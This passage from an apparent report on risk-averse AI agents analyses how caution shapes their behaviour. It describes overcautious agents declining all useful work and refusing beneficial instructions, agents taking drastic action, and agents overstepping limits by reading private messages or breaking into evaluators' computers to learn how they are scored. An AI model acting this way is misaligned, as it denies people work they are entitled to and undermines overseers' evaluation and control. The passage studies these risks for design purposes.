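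A user's attitude to risk cannot be the only guide, because an agent's mistakes may harm other people. Rethink Priorities points out that a reckless agent can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability, and therefore also asks what limits developers should set on agents' attitudes to risk. A required check could be one such limit, since it would apply even when the user was happy to take the risk.

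### Refusing useful work and causing harm by looking

A cautious agent can avoid mistakes by doing very little. With 100 projects like the one in the one-look problem and a fee of 4 per look, accepting every project would earn 400 on average and checking every project first would earn 300. An agent with a = 0.5 would decline them all, so it would earn nothing but never lose money. It would get a perfect score on a safety test that counted only mistakes. Some critics of risk-averse AIs worry that training could make agents generally reluctant to act in this way.

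Forethought describes a more serious version, in which an AI is risk-averse about human welfare as well as its own resources. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly but would add a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. It might also take drastic action to prevent such an outcome. Paying the AI only partly solves this problem. If the AI is at least 90% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to about ten. But when the initial risk is very low, an ordinary instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would have to be 99.9% sure. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

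Gathering information can do harm too. An agent may read private messages, overload a system with tests, or break something to see how it works. It might break into another organisation's computers to find out how its evaluators score its work.

If looking harms other people and the agent's objective doesn't count that harm, making the agent look more also makes it do more harm. If each listen in the tiger problem without an exit also did 1 unit of damage to a neighbour, an agent with a = 0.1 would do 2.7 times as much damage as a risk-neutral agent, because it listens that much more. The designer could add the neighbour's loss to the agent's objective or limit how often the agent may listen. A shield that reviewed only changes to a system would still let the agent read any file it could open, so the shield would need to review looks too.
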